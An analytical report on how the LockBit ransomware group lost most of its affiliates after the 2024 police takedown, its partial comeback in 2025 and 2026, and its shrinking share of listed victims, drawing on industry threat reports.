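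On 19 February 2024, police from several countries took over LockBit's sites. Britain's National Crime Agency, which led the operation, seized the system that affiliates used to build attacks and obtained the software's source code and information about 194 affiliates. Seven days later, LockBit claimed to be back in operation, which was fast for a restoration of software and servers.

LockBit's affiliates did not come back as quickly. By May 2024, the number of active affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69, according to the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*, and monthly attacks in the UK had fallen by 73%. The remaining affiliates appeared to be less skilled. LockBit filled its new leak site partly with old victims and with attacks that used other groups' software. A year after the takedown, a researcher at the security company Secureworks told Computer Weekly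 that affiliates had moved to other schemes or gone independent.

LockBit was among several groups that stopped listing new victims in the second quarter of 2025, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2025). It returned that September, 19 months after the takedown, with a new version of its software and asked new affiliates for a deposit of only about $500. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026) calls this a confirmed comeback, with LockBit rising to fourth place among ransomware groups in early 2026. GuidePoint Security's *GRIT Q2 2026 Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2026) put its share at 5% in the second quarter of 2026.

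LockBit then seems to have slipped again. It is not among the leading groups named in the third-quarter Nord Security figures reported in Palmer's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026). IntelFusions' *LockBit leads a four-fold jump in Dutch leak-site listings* (2026) counted 26 and 33 new LockBit victims in two consecutive weeks of June, but four to ten a week from early August to early September.

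| Period | LockBit's share of listed victims or attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Two years before the takedown | Over 25% | Cisco Talos |
| October–December 2025 | 3.3% (79 of 2,416) | Check Point Research |
| January–March 2026 | 7.7% (163 of 2,122) | Check Point Research |
| April–June 2026 | 5% | GuidePoint Security |
| July–September 2026 | At most 3.8% | Calculated from Palmer, where the third-largest group had 110 of 2,894 |

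These companies count in different ways, and the criminals write the victim lists themselves. Check Point Research warns that some of LockBit's recent victims may be recycled or invented. But LockBit's drop from a quarter of the total to less than a tenth is far too large for counting problems to explain.

LockBit depended on its partners roughly as the betting agent depends on money. It could do little without them, and restoring a backup would not bring them back. Rivals were also competing for them. Palmer reports that the founder of The Gentlemen, the most active group in the third quarter of 2026, attracted partners from another group, Qilin, by letting them keep 90% of each ransom instead of the usual 70% to 80%.

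Competition is only part of the reason for LockBit's slow recovery. Britain, the US and Australia sanctioned its leader in May 2024, and GuidePoint Security says sanctions still limit what the group can earn from American victims. American victims made up more than half of the total in the past but only about 21% in early 2026. A group that lost its servers to an ordinary breakdown might have kept far more of its partners.

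Other groups' histories suggest that losing partners can end a group even without police action. RansomHub, once among the most active groups, collapsed in 2025 after what appeared to be a breakdown of trust with its affiliates, with no confirmed police action. Among the defunct groups that GuidePoint Security has followed, the most consistent warning signs were departing affiliates, abandoned servers and internal disputes. Groups that disappear sometimes return. A group called Ransomware Blog disappeared in mid-2024, came back, became well established by May 2025, and went silent again about a year later.

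LockBit's loss of market share did little lasting harm to ransomware as a business. Attacks in the third quarter rose 50% from a year earlier, to 2,894, and affiliates who leave one group tend to reappear in others. The founder of The Gentlemen, another ransomware group, once worked with LockBit, according to Check Point Research.
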